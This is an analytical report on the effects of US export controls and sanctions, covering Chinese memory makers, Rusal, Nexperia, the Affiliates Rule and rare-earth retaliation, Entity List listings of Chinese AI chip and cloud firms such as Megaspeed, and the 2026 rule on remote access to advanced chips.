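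The controls now affect the quality of the new plants more than their number, because the firms cannot buy banned machines, however much money they have. The investment bank Macquarie estimates that CXMT gets about 65 percent as much memory from each wafer as the best plants do. At that rate, 15 percent of the world's wafers would yield about 10 percent of its memory if all the other makers matched the best plants. Another bank, Nomura, puts CXMT at least three years behind the leaders.

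CXMT is trying to get around the limit by changing the layout of the memory cell. Conventional DRAM cells have an area of 6F², where F is the smallest feature the plant can print, and CXMT has tested prototypes with an area of 4F². With features of 16 nanometres, the new layout would fit as much memory on a chip as the old layout would with features of about 13 nanometres. CXMT could then gain density without better lithography, somewhat as YMTC did with its bonded wafers. Nomura does not expect large volumes before 2027 or 2028. Micron has left the layout out of its plans because it thinks the capacitor, the part of the cell that stores the charge, limits density.

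YMTC struggles with etching. Each added layer makes the holes through the stack deeper relative to their width, and Chinese machines cannot yet cut them as evenly as foreign ones. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told The Korea Times that Chinese toolmakers also face foreign patents and long testing before a chipmaker will trust a new machine. CXMT has begun making HBM in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. But no Chinese company yet makes it in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year*), which limits Chinese AI chips.

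High prices make CXMT's cost disadvantage hard to see in its accounts. Suppose a leading maker spends $65 to produce an amount of memory that costs CXMT $100, because CXMT needs about 50% more wafers. At a price of $300, both make large profits. If AI demand slows after the new plants open and the price falls to $80, the leading maker still earns $15 while CXMT loses $20. CXMT would then need government money again, or Chinese customers willing to pay more for a domestic supplier.

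## Rusal and Nexperia: restrictions that left other buyers short

Laptop makers could keep buying from CXMT and YMTC because no US measure stopped those firms from selling to them. Customers of two other companies, Rusal and Nexperia, had more trouble. In April 2018 the US Treasury imposed a financial sanction on Rusal, the largest aluminium producer outside China, and buyers around the world had to work out whether they could still buy its metal. In October 2025 carmakers ran short of simple chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, after the US had widened the Entity List, the Dutch government had taken powers over the company and China had blocked its exports. The US lifted or suspended its measures against both suppliers within ten months but kept those against their owners.

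### Rusal: a sanction on buying

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Rusal on its SDN List on 6 April 2018. Unlike an Entity List entry, the listing covered purchases from Rusal as well as sales to it. OFAC's target was Rusal's owner, the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska. According to Thompson Hine (2019), OFAC named seven oligarchs and 12 related companies that day, citing Russia's conduct in Crimea and Syria and its cyber activities.

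American companies had to wind down their dealings with Rusal. *OFAC Announces Intent to Terminate Sanctions on En+ Group, Rusal and EuroSibEnergo* explains that foreign companies risked sanctions themselves if they knowingly helped with significant transactions for Rusal. European and Japanese buyers, banks and shippers therefore had reason to pull back too. The London Metal Exchange, whose prices are the industry benchmark, stopped accepting newly produced Rusal metal in its warehouses.

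Aluminium cost about $2,000 a tonne in London before the announcement. On 19 April it passed $2,700, its highest price since 2011. Alumina, which smelters turn into aluminium, rose from roughly $400 a tonne to about $700 over the same two weeks.

Rusal made about 6 percent of the world's aluminium, but about 13 percent of the aluminium made outside China. China made more than half of the world's total but taxed exports of raw metal, so little of its output could replace Rusal's.

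Rusal's alumina was harder to replace. The company owned the Aughinish refinery in Ireland, the largest in Europe, which supplied smelters in several countries. Smelters cannot wait for a late delivery, because the metal in their cells starts to freeze within hours of a shutdown and restarting takes months. Alumina was already scarce because Brazilian authorities had ordered Alunorte, the largest refinery outside China, to halve its output after floods in February. The sanction therefore explains the sudden jump in alumina prices in April better than it explains the high prices during the rest of the year.

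### Six extensions and a removal

OFAC first gave Rusal's customers until 5 June to wind down their contracts. On 23 April it moved the deadline to 23 October and said that the company could leave the list if Deripaska gave up control. The price of aluminium fell by about 7 percent that day. OFAC then extended the deadline five more times, to 12 November, 12 December, 7 January, 21 January and finally 28 January 2019. The later extensions gave the companies time to change their governance and move shares away from Deripaska, according to Willkie's *OFAC extends time for RUSAL* (2019).

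Rusal's smelters made about as much aluminium in 2018 as in 2017. The price spike came from fear of losing the metal, and much of that fear faded once buyers knew they could keep taking deliveries. By the end of the year aluminium cost less than it had before the sanction. The short extensions still caused trouble, because metal buyers usually negotiate next year's contracts in the autumn and could not tell whether it would be legal to buy from Rusal under them.

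OFAC removed Rusal, its parent En+ and the power company EuroSibEnergo from the list on 27 January 2019, after 296 days. Deripaska had to cut his stake in En+ from 70 percent to 44.95 percent and give up control of the group. En+ had to give its own board and Rusal's a majority of independent directors, and OFAC required continuing audits, certifications and reports. The London Metal Exchange then lifted its suspension (Reed Smith, 2019).

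The Treasury could say that the sanction had worked, since Oleg Deripaska, whom it wanted to punish, had lost control of his main business. He remained under sanctions himself. Critics doubted that the change meant much. BOFIT (2019), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, pointed out that some of the shares had gone to VTB, a Russian state bank, and that the sale did little to loosen the companies' ties to the Russian government. The House of Representatives voted by a wide margin to block the lifting of sanctions on the companies, but the measure failed in the Senate, according to Mondaq's *US indicates intent to de-list entities owned or controlled by Oleg Deripaska* (2019).

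ZTE's ban had also ended in a negotiated change of management, but Rusal's customers could keep buying throughout the talks. European ambassadors also urged Congress to accept the lifting of sanctions, because their countries' smelters and factories depended on Rusal.

### Nexperia: how the parts ran out

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other basic chips. Most cost a few cents each, and a car contains hundreds of them. Press reports put Nexperia's share of the world market for such chips in cars at about 40 percent. It makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, and in 2025 it sent about 70 percent of its products to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging and testing. Its owner was Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive.

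| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | BIS lists Wingtech |
| June 2025 | US officials reportedly press the Dutch government to have Zhang replaced |
| 29 September 2025 | The Affiliates Rule takes effect, extending Wingtech's listing to Nexperia |
| 30 September | The Dutch economy minister takes power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions |
| 4 October | China blocks exports of Nexperia's finished products |
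| 7 to 13 October | An Amsterdam court suspends Zhang and puts Wingtech's shares under an administrator |
| 30 October | Trump and Xi agree a trade truce in Busan, South Korea |
| 10 November | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule |
| 19 November | The Dutch minister suspends his order |

Carmakers ran short because China, responding to the Dutch order, stopped Nexperia's exports from the country. The shortage was not a direct result of the Entity List, although the order of events makes it look like one. The listing of Wingtech had no visible effect on Nexperia's customers for ten months. It did hurt Wingtech, which agreed within months to sell its phone assembly business to Luxshare, a Chinese rival. Nexperia was a separate legal entity and could go on buying American goods. The Affiliates Rule would have changed that after a short transition period, but BIS suspended the rule before the period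 ended. The rule would not have barred Nexperia from selling.

The extent of US pressure behind the Dutch order is disputed. Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German regulators scrutinize Nexperia transactions amid US export pressures* (2025) reports that US officials told The Hague in June that Nexperia would remain under US controls unless it replaced Zhang and separated further from Wingtech. Zhang declined to resign, and the Dutch government acted a day after the Affiliates Rule took effect. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the government was trying to win Nexperia an exemption from that rule.

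The ministry nevertheless said it had acted "solely" because of governance failings at Nexperia, according to All About Industries' *Netherlands orders oversight of Nexperia*. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) described the threat as Europe losing technological knowledge and capabilities. Independent evidence supports this account. The law firm CMS reports that other Nexperia board members had considered going to court before the minister intervened. The Amsterdam court then found good reason to doubt how Zhang had run the company, citing conflicts of interest, his conduct and broken commitments to the Dutch government, according to Loyens & Loeff.

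The American rule probably affected the timing of the Dutch intervention and made it more damaging to leave Zhang in place. But it cannot explain the court's findings, and the board's dispute with him might have led the Dutch to intervene anyway. The listing was therefore one of several causes of the shortage, and carmakers lost parts only after two other governments had made their own decisions.

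### The shortage and what followed

European and Japanese carmakers warned within weeks that their stocks were running low. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico at the end of October, cut production in the United States and Canada, and later estimated the cost at about ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion). Volkswagen and others kept their lines running by searching distributors for parts and paying far more than usual.

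China began granting exemptions for civilian customers after the Busan summit. Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025) reports that the Dutch minister suspended his order after talks with Beijing. Supply did not return to normal at once, because Nexperia's Dutch management had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October in a payment dispute. The Chinese plant could lawfully export chips but was short of wafers to make them. In Evertiq's *Nexperia navigates China challenges* (2025), Nexperia warned that supply would not fully recover unless its own Chinese units cooperated.

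The dispute within Nexperia continued after the governments had settled. Nexperia's Chinese arm now operates separately, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia eist 2 miljard dollar van Wingtech in rechtszaken*. *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan from Nexperia and others. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang Xuezheng and two Chinese Nexperia companies for about $2 billion. It accuses them of building a separate Chinese supply chain that competes with it, according to Wingtech's account in The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

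Wingtech has rejected a plan for it to keep the Chinese operations and hold a minority stake in the rest, Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports. Court rulings have since made a settlement harder. A Dongguan court barred six parties from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia. On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no force in China and that anyone who breaches the Chinese orders may face liability there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. The Dutch intervened to keep Nexperia's know-how in Europe. A year later carmakers can get their parts again, but a Chinese competitor has emerged from the company's largest packaging plant.

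### The Affiliates Rule and rare earths

The Affiliates Rule follows a test that OFAC had long applied to companies owned by people on the SDN List. The rule adds up the stakes of all listed owners, so it covers a company if two listed firms own 30 and 20 percent of it. It also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed firm owns 60 percent of company A, and A owns 50 percent of company B, the rule covers B even though the listed firm's indirect share of B is only 30 percent. According to *BIS's 50% Rule* in the National Law Review, control without ownership does not count. A 44.95 percent stake like Deripaska's would fall outside the rule unless other listed parties owned enough to bring the total to 50 percent.

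The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. On 9 October 2025, ten days after it began, China announced a large expansion of its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, magnets, lasers and chipmaking. The new controls would have covered some foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule covers foreign chips made with American tools. Beijing named the Affiliates Rule among its grievances. It had probably prepared such detailed controls earlier, so the rule is more likely to have led China to announce them than to draft them.

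At Busan, China suspended its October controls for a year and agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to the National Law Review. In exchange, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* argues that effective Chinese retaliation made Trump back down. That is a fair reading of this exchange, although the truce also covered tariffs, and neither side has published what it would have accepted without the rare-earth threat.

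BIS has since extended the suspension to match the truce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the two countries would extend the truce to 10 January 2027. Only BIS could extend the suspension, and exporters waited six weeks to learn whether it would. BIS issued the extension on 5 November without giving a reason of its own, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes. On 9 November, the day the BIS extension took effect, China extended its rare-earth pause to the same date, The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports.

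The truce has held despite some strain. The Commerce Department tightened its AI chip rules on 16 November, but eight days later China extended its suspension of mineral restrictions to 27 January, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will take effect again in January.

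China kept some of its leverage in the exchange because the licensing rules it had introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earths stayed in force. Yttrium, one of the seven, protects turbine blades in aircraft engines and gas power plants. UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions* cites figures showing that Japan received 4 tonnes of yttrium oxide from China in September 2026, down from 51 tonnes a year earlier. Yttrium cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China.

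Beijing also has its own list, which works much like the Entity List. In June 2026 it barred exports of Chinese dual-use goods to ten American firms, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are central to Washington's plan to produce rare earths and magnets at home. Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling lists* argues that Beijing chose firms that depend on Chinese inputs, in sectors where its own exporters would lose almost nothing. The ban came two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its 1260H list.

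### When a restriction on a supplier lasts

The damage a restriction does depends on the supplier's share of the goods that a particular buyer can use and on its rivals' spare capacity. The supplier's share of the whole industry is a poor guide. Rusal had 6 percent of world aluminium, and Nexperia's sales were well under 1 percent of the world chip market, yet restrictions on both left other buyers short. If a firm that supplies 40 of every 100 units of a part is cut off, and the rivals that make the other 60 can raise their output by a tenth, they add 6 units and buyers are still 34 short.

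Higher prices do little to ease such a shortage when the part is cheap. Suppose a car needs 500 simple chips at five cents each, or $25 in total. A carmaker would rather pay ten times as much than leave a $30,000 car unfinished, so higher prices affect who gets the chips without reducing demand much. The aluminium shortage was easier to manage because some buyers could draw on stocks or delay orders.

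How long the shortage lasts then depends on how long buyers take to approve a substitute. A buyer of standard aluminium can usually switch within weeks if it can find the metal, because one bar is much like another. A carmaker, like the PC makers that tested CXMT's memory, often needs months, because it has to test a new diode in the brake or steering unit that will use it. If it has six weeks of stock and approval takes six months, it will have no diodes to fit for about twenty weeks, even if several other suppliers make an equivalent part.

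Phasing in a restriction also gives buyers time to find other suppliers. The United States put a 200 percent tariff on Russian aluminium in 2023, and in February 2025 the European Union adopted a ban on Russian primary aluminium that allowed limited imports for a year. By then many buyers had moved away from Rusal, and prices did not jump as they had in 2018. Customers resisted these measures far less than the 2018 restrictions, which covered much the same metal.

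The target country's power to retaliate mattered more in the Nexperia case than in Rusal's. In 2018 Russian lawmakers proposed cutting off titanium, which Boeing needed, but dropped the idea, and the pressure to relieve Rusal came mostly from its customers. China could stop Nexperia's chips at its own border and could also restrict rare earths. Such retaliation costs the seller's country little when the goods earn little money. At Chinese prices, the 51 tonnes of yttrium oxide that Japan received in September 2025 were worth less than $500,000.

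## Listings of AI computing firms, from supercomputer centres to Megaspeed

Foreign customers had little reason to complain when BIS listed a Chinese supercomputer centre or AI chip start-up, because such firms sold almost nothing abroad. The effect of a listing depended on what the firm could build or buy instead. Supercomputer builders had Chinese processors in development before BIS first listed them in 2015. AI chip designers own no plants and lost access to TSMC. Cloud companies raised a new problem, because a Chinese customer can rent American chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing anything.

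### The supercomputer centres of 2015

In February 2015 BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres, in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS said the university had built two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, with American processors, and that it believed the machines were used for nuclear weapons work. Tianhe-2 was then first in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers. It contained 32,000 Intel processors and 48,000 Intel accelerators, chips that take over the heaviest calculations. Its builders planned to roughly double its speed in 2015 with newer Intel accelerators. But the US government had told Intel in August 2014 that it needed a licence for such sales, and then refused to grant one.

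Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, took first place from Tianhe-2 in June 2016, 16 months after the listing. It had no American processors. The table gives speeds in petaflops (thousands of trillions of calculations a second).

| Machine | Date in the ranking | Speed | Main processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | 2.6 | Intel and Nvidia |
| Sunway BlueLight | November 2011 | 0.8 | Chinese |
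| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | 33.9 | Intel |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 93.0 | Chinese |
| Tianhe-2, upgraded | June 2018 | 61.4 | Intel, with Chinese accelerators |

The listing probably did not backfire, although TaihuLight seemed to show that it had. Designing a processor takes several years, and the Shanghai centre that designed TaihuLight's had already supplied an earlier chip of the same family for BlueLight in 2011. The defence university had also used its own processors in minor roles in both Tianhe machines. Most of the replacement was therefore under way before 2015.

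The listing had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2. In July 2015 the university presented a plan to upgrade it with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. The university was probably already developing this chip too, since it presented the plan within five months of the listing, but it would have had little reason to prefer it if Intel's accelerator had been available. The upgraded machine entered the ranking about three years after the Intel version was due, and it still used Intel processors installed before the listing.

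TaihuLight was also a less complete replacement than its first place on the TOP500 list suggests. The TOP500 test mainly measures arithmetic speed. In a second test, which depends more on fetching data from memory, TaihuLight at first reached 0.37 petaflops, against 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2.

### Sugon, Hygon and Phytium

BIS listed Sugon, a maker of servers and supercomputers, in June 2019, together with Hygon, a processor designer in which Sugon held a large stake. Hygon had based its processors on a design licensed from the American chipmaker AMD in 2016, in a deal worth $293 million. A few weeks before the listing, AMD had said it would not share newer designs.

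Hygon kept developing the design it already had. Its revenue rose from about RMB 0.4 billion in 2019 to RMB 9.2 billion in 2024. Chinese ministries and state companies were replacing foreign computers in those years, and Hygon's chips could run software written for Intel and AMD machines. Sugon's revenue grew more slowly, from RMB 9.1 billion in 2018 to RMB 14.4 billion in 2023.

In April 2021 BIS listed Phytium, another processor designer, along with the Shanghai centre that designed TaihuLight's chip and four more supercomputing centres. The Washington Post had just reported that a Chinese military research centre used a computer with Phytium chips to simulate hypersonic missiles. TSMC made those chips in Taiwan. Phytium's entry had no footnote, so the foreign direct product rule for listed firms did not cover the chips, but TSMC stopped taking new orders from Phytium anyway, according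 to press reports. Alchip, a Taiwanese company that prepared Phytium's designs for production, had earned 39 percent of its 2020 revenue from Phytium. Its revenue still rose by almost half in 2021 because other orders more than replaced the lost business.

Phytium publishes no regular accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how well it replaced TSMC. The listing came too late to affect the next Sunway supercomputer, which the trade press reported had passed 1,000 petaflops in March 2021, a month before BIS acted. China has not entered the machine in the ranking.

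In October 2022, BIS attached Footnote 4 to Phytium, Sugon, Hygon and the supercomputing centres. Foreign foundries then needed a licence to make chips for any of them, a requirement that Phytium's original listing had not imposed.

### Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads

BIS applied the Footnote 4 designation to the best-known Chinese AI chip start-ups when it first listed them. It listed Cambricon in December 2022, and Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the 2023 rule covered 13 entities, counting subsidiaries.

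Biren lost its foundry a year before BIS listed it. In August 2022, Biren presented its first AI processor, which TSMC made on a 7-nanometre process. After BIS introduced item-based chip controls that October, TSMC suspended production for Biren while it checked whether the processor exceeded the new limits. Biren said it did not. As with SMIC and extreme ultraviolet machines, the listing mostly blocked supplies the firm had already lost.

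The three firms' revenue, in millions of RMB, shows how small they were when they lost their foreign foundries:

| | Cambricon | Biren | Moore Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 729 | 0.5 | 46 |
| 2023 | 709 | 62 | 124 |
| 2024 | 1,174 | 337 | 438 |
| 2025 | 11,000 to 12,000 (company forecast) | 59 (first half only) | 1,450 to 1,520 (company forecast) |

Cambricon's revenue did not grow for a year after its listing, and it lost about RMB 2.1 billion over 2022 and 2023. Its sales then rose roughly tenfold in 2025, but little of that growth came from the listing. Cambricon gained customers when Washington stopped sales of the H20, the best AI chip Nvidia could still sell in China, in April 2025. Washington allowed sales again that summer, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, which also brought Cambricon customers.

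The listing affected how many chips Cambricon could supply. None of the three could go back to TSMC for its AI chips, and according to press reports, SMIC is the main replacement. They have to share SMIC's scarce 7-nanometre capacity with Huawei, which has priority, so a start-up with a good design and eager customers can still be short of finished chips.

Investors still backed Moore Threads, which raised RMB 8 billion in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren, which raised about HK$5.6 billion in Hong Kong a month later.

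### Sophgo and the dies made at TSMC

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. According to press reports, the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo and informed the US government.

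Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. BIS listed it in January 2025 for helping the Chinese government pursue its goal of making advanced chips domestically. The listing rule did not publicly establish how the dies had reached Huawei.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told him TSMC made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies, so 2 million would be enough for 1 million processors. Allen estimated that about a quarter of the processors failed when Huawei's suppliers packaged them, which would leave about 750,000. These figures rest on unnamed officials, but even half as many dies would have been a major supply for a company with no lawful access to TSMC.

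Huawei's own listing did not prevent this, because TSMC had to refuse only the orders it knew, or had reason to know, were for Huawei. Listing Sophgo afterwards could not recover the dies. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), issued in the same week, required foundries to presume that any chip made on an advanced process was a restricted AI chip, even if no company named in the order was on a list. A foundry could overcome the presumption if an approved company had designed or packaged the chip, or if the designer met set criteria (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

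### Inspur and the new server makers

Listings constrained server makers less than they did chip designers, because server makers could buy finished processors through companies that BIS had not named. In March 2023, BIS listed Inspur Group, the parent of China's largest server maker. The subsidiary that made the servers, Inspur Electronic Information, was a separate legal entity and could keep buying from American suppliers. Its revenue fell about 5 percent that year and rose 74 percent in 2024, to RMB 115 billion.

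In March 2025, BIS listed the subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information, and five other Inspur companies, this time with Footnote 4. Inspur Electronic Information had roughly doubled its inventories during 2024, to about RMB 40 billion, and its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was 45 percent higher than a year earlier. The two years between its parent's listing and its own had given it time to stock up, much as Huawei did in the year before the chip rule.

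The same rule listed Nettrix, a server maker that former Sugon executives had founded in late 2019, about six months after BIS listed Sugon. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Nettrix had become one of China's largest makers of AI servers and had bought from Nvidia and Intel. These purchases did not violate any listing, and BIS did not list Nettrix until more than five years after its founding.

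### Megaspeed and Apex

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, grew even faster. Alice Huang helped spin it off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in early 2023, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. Within about two years, the company was the largest buyer of Nvidia's processors in South-East Asia. Bloomberg used trade records from Malaysia and Indonesia to estimate Megaspeed's purchases at about $4.6 billion.

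Much of the money appears to have come from customers. In January 2024 Megaspeed signed a service agreement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, and in June Apex prepaid Megaspeed up to $474 million. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement was for renting AI computing power and that the payment worked like a deposit. In return, Apex took security over equipment and intellectual property belonging to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Reuters gives a figure of about $4.2 billion in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. That figure comes from one unnamed person and includes payments to other companies, so it does not necessarily conflict with the $474 million.

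The US Commerce Department has been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) gives the timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected a site with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, and no charges were public when Megaspeed was listed.

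BIS listed Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not claim to have proved that any chip had reached China, and it did not publish its evidence against Apex in particular.

All the companies that have commented reject the suspicion. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" because Apex had "never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". Megaspeed says it complies with US law and has hired an American law firm to check. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that the check will include an inventory of its AI chips. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that MSFusion, a Malaysian company on the list, denied any ownership links with Megaspeed. It also quotes an analyst who objected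 that Washington now restricts firms for presumed risks rather than proven violations. He is right that presumed risk is the standard, but BIS has applied it to listings for years.

Alibaba has said it will use every legal means. It won a first ruling in October against the Pentagon over the 1260H list, but Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review. Its more likely route is a request to the End-User Review Committee, which can remove a name only by unanimous vote.

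Commerce listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. By then Megaspeed was at the centre of a political scandal over a personal relationship between Alice Huang, who had left the company, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly on 13 November that Commerce had still not listed Megaspeed. The listing therefore came too late to stop Megaspeed's growth, and pressure from Congress and the Treasury probably determined its date.

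### The missing Footnote 4

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips. BIS left Footnote 4 off all seven entries, although it had used it for Chinese firms listed over advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs its processors in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. McGuire reasons that without the footnote the listing does not cover goods made there.

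Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a footnote is only one way to bring foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction. The separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips also does this, and it applies worldwide, whatever the buyer's name. BIS kept that rule in its November changes, so an Nvidia AI processor made in Taiwan is already under US jurisdiction, and a seller needs a licence to send it to Megaspeed.

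The counter-argument is stronger for advanced AI chips, but McGuire's point holds for goods below the limits of the chip rule. Megaspeed may still be able to buy some slower foreign-made AI chips, networking chips and other data-centre hardware. A data centre needs such parts to keep running, so the missing footnote could matter even if Megaspeed receives no more top processors. McGuire allows that BIS may have left the footnote off by mistake.

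The listing also means that BIS now presumes denial when a seller applies to supply Megaspeed. Since 19 November sellers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in Singapore or Malaysia, apart from companies with American parents, but BIS decides other applications case by case. Apex was under tighter controls before its listing. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that BIS already required a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it was. For Apex the listing mainly extends the licence requirement to ordinary American goods and adds the presumption of denial.

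Some of the damage to Megaspeed may come from Malaysia, whose trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the seven firms. That advice could affect servers Megaspeed already owns, whereas a footnote mostly affects what it can still buy.

### Renting chips

Chinese companies could originally use American chips outside China even if the companies were listed or the chips could not be shipped to China. BIS had said in a 2009 opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed where they were and the customer received only results. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, was renting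 access to Nvidia chips it could not buy.

BIS narrowed that opinion with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, four days before BIS listed Megaspeed. Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. (The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an order by President Trump.) The rule also covers companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in any of these places.

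The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it provides Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s, or 95 standard servers. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have the same rating as H100s. That is 2.7 times the threshold. The same training on 760 chips would take about five months, so the threshold slows a project of that size but does not prevent it.

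Megaspeed's business was far larger. If each Nvidia chip cost $40,000, including its share of a server, $4.6 billion would buy 115,000 chips, and renting out 1 percent of them would be enough to cross the threshold.

Several details determine how much the rule covers:

- The count includes separate sites if a network joins them so that they work as a single pool, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.
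- An operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips have arrived needs a licence, even though it bought the chips lawfully.
- A data centre that already did so before the rule must have a licence by 17 February 2027. Merely applying by then is not enough, according to the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026).
- A customer from another country counts if it trains models for a Chinese company.
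- Computing used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users is exempt, if the companies file a report.

AnJie Broad also points out that BIS has not made clear whether it counts customers' use separately or together. If three unrelated Chinese customers each rent 5 million units at the same site, their combined 15 million is over the threshold, but none of them exceeds it alone. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on which count BIS means.

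The rule also sets out how BIS reads a 2023 control that requires a licence to ship advanced chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent. BIS states that the control has always covered shipments to a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power, and it advises anyone who broke the requirement to report themselves. Holland & Knight presents this as an expansive "clarification". Many operators had read the earlier opinions to mean that renting was lawful at any scale. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed rented "much of" its capacity to Alibaba, so under the new reading it could matter whether Alibaba's share was more than half.

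### From names to uses

Megaspeed shows why BIS moved to controlling how chips are used. The company went from a spin-off to a multibillion-dollar buyer in about two years, and BIS took roughly two more to investigate and list it. Listing it does not stop another cloud company from renting chips to the same customers, and neither does a ban on shipments to China, because the chips never go there. BIS calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as treating remote access as a form of diversion.

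Customers' identities still matter under the rule, but sellers now have to establish them. Sellers must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the Chinese use. The rule works best where the customer's parent is easy to identify, as with Alibaba and Apex, and is likely to work less well for a small buyer with unclear ownership.

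A control on uses also imposes work and expense on more companies than a listing does. Every seller of advanced AI chips has to question even data centres that have never dealt with China. BIS imposed separate licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion there, and even shipments to American companies in those countries are exempt only if the seller reports them monthly. According to National Law Review (2026), BIS removed two of the ways a foundry could show that an advanced chip was harmless if the chip's designer is from China, another restricted country or one of those five. Holland & Knight expects Israeli designers without prior approval to face immediate disruption, although Israel is an American ally.

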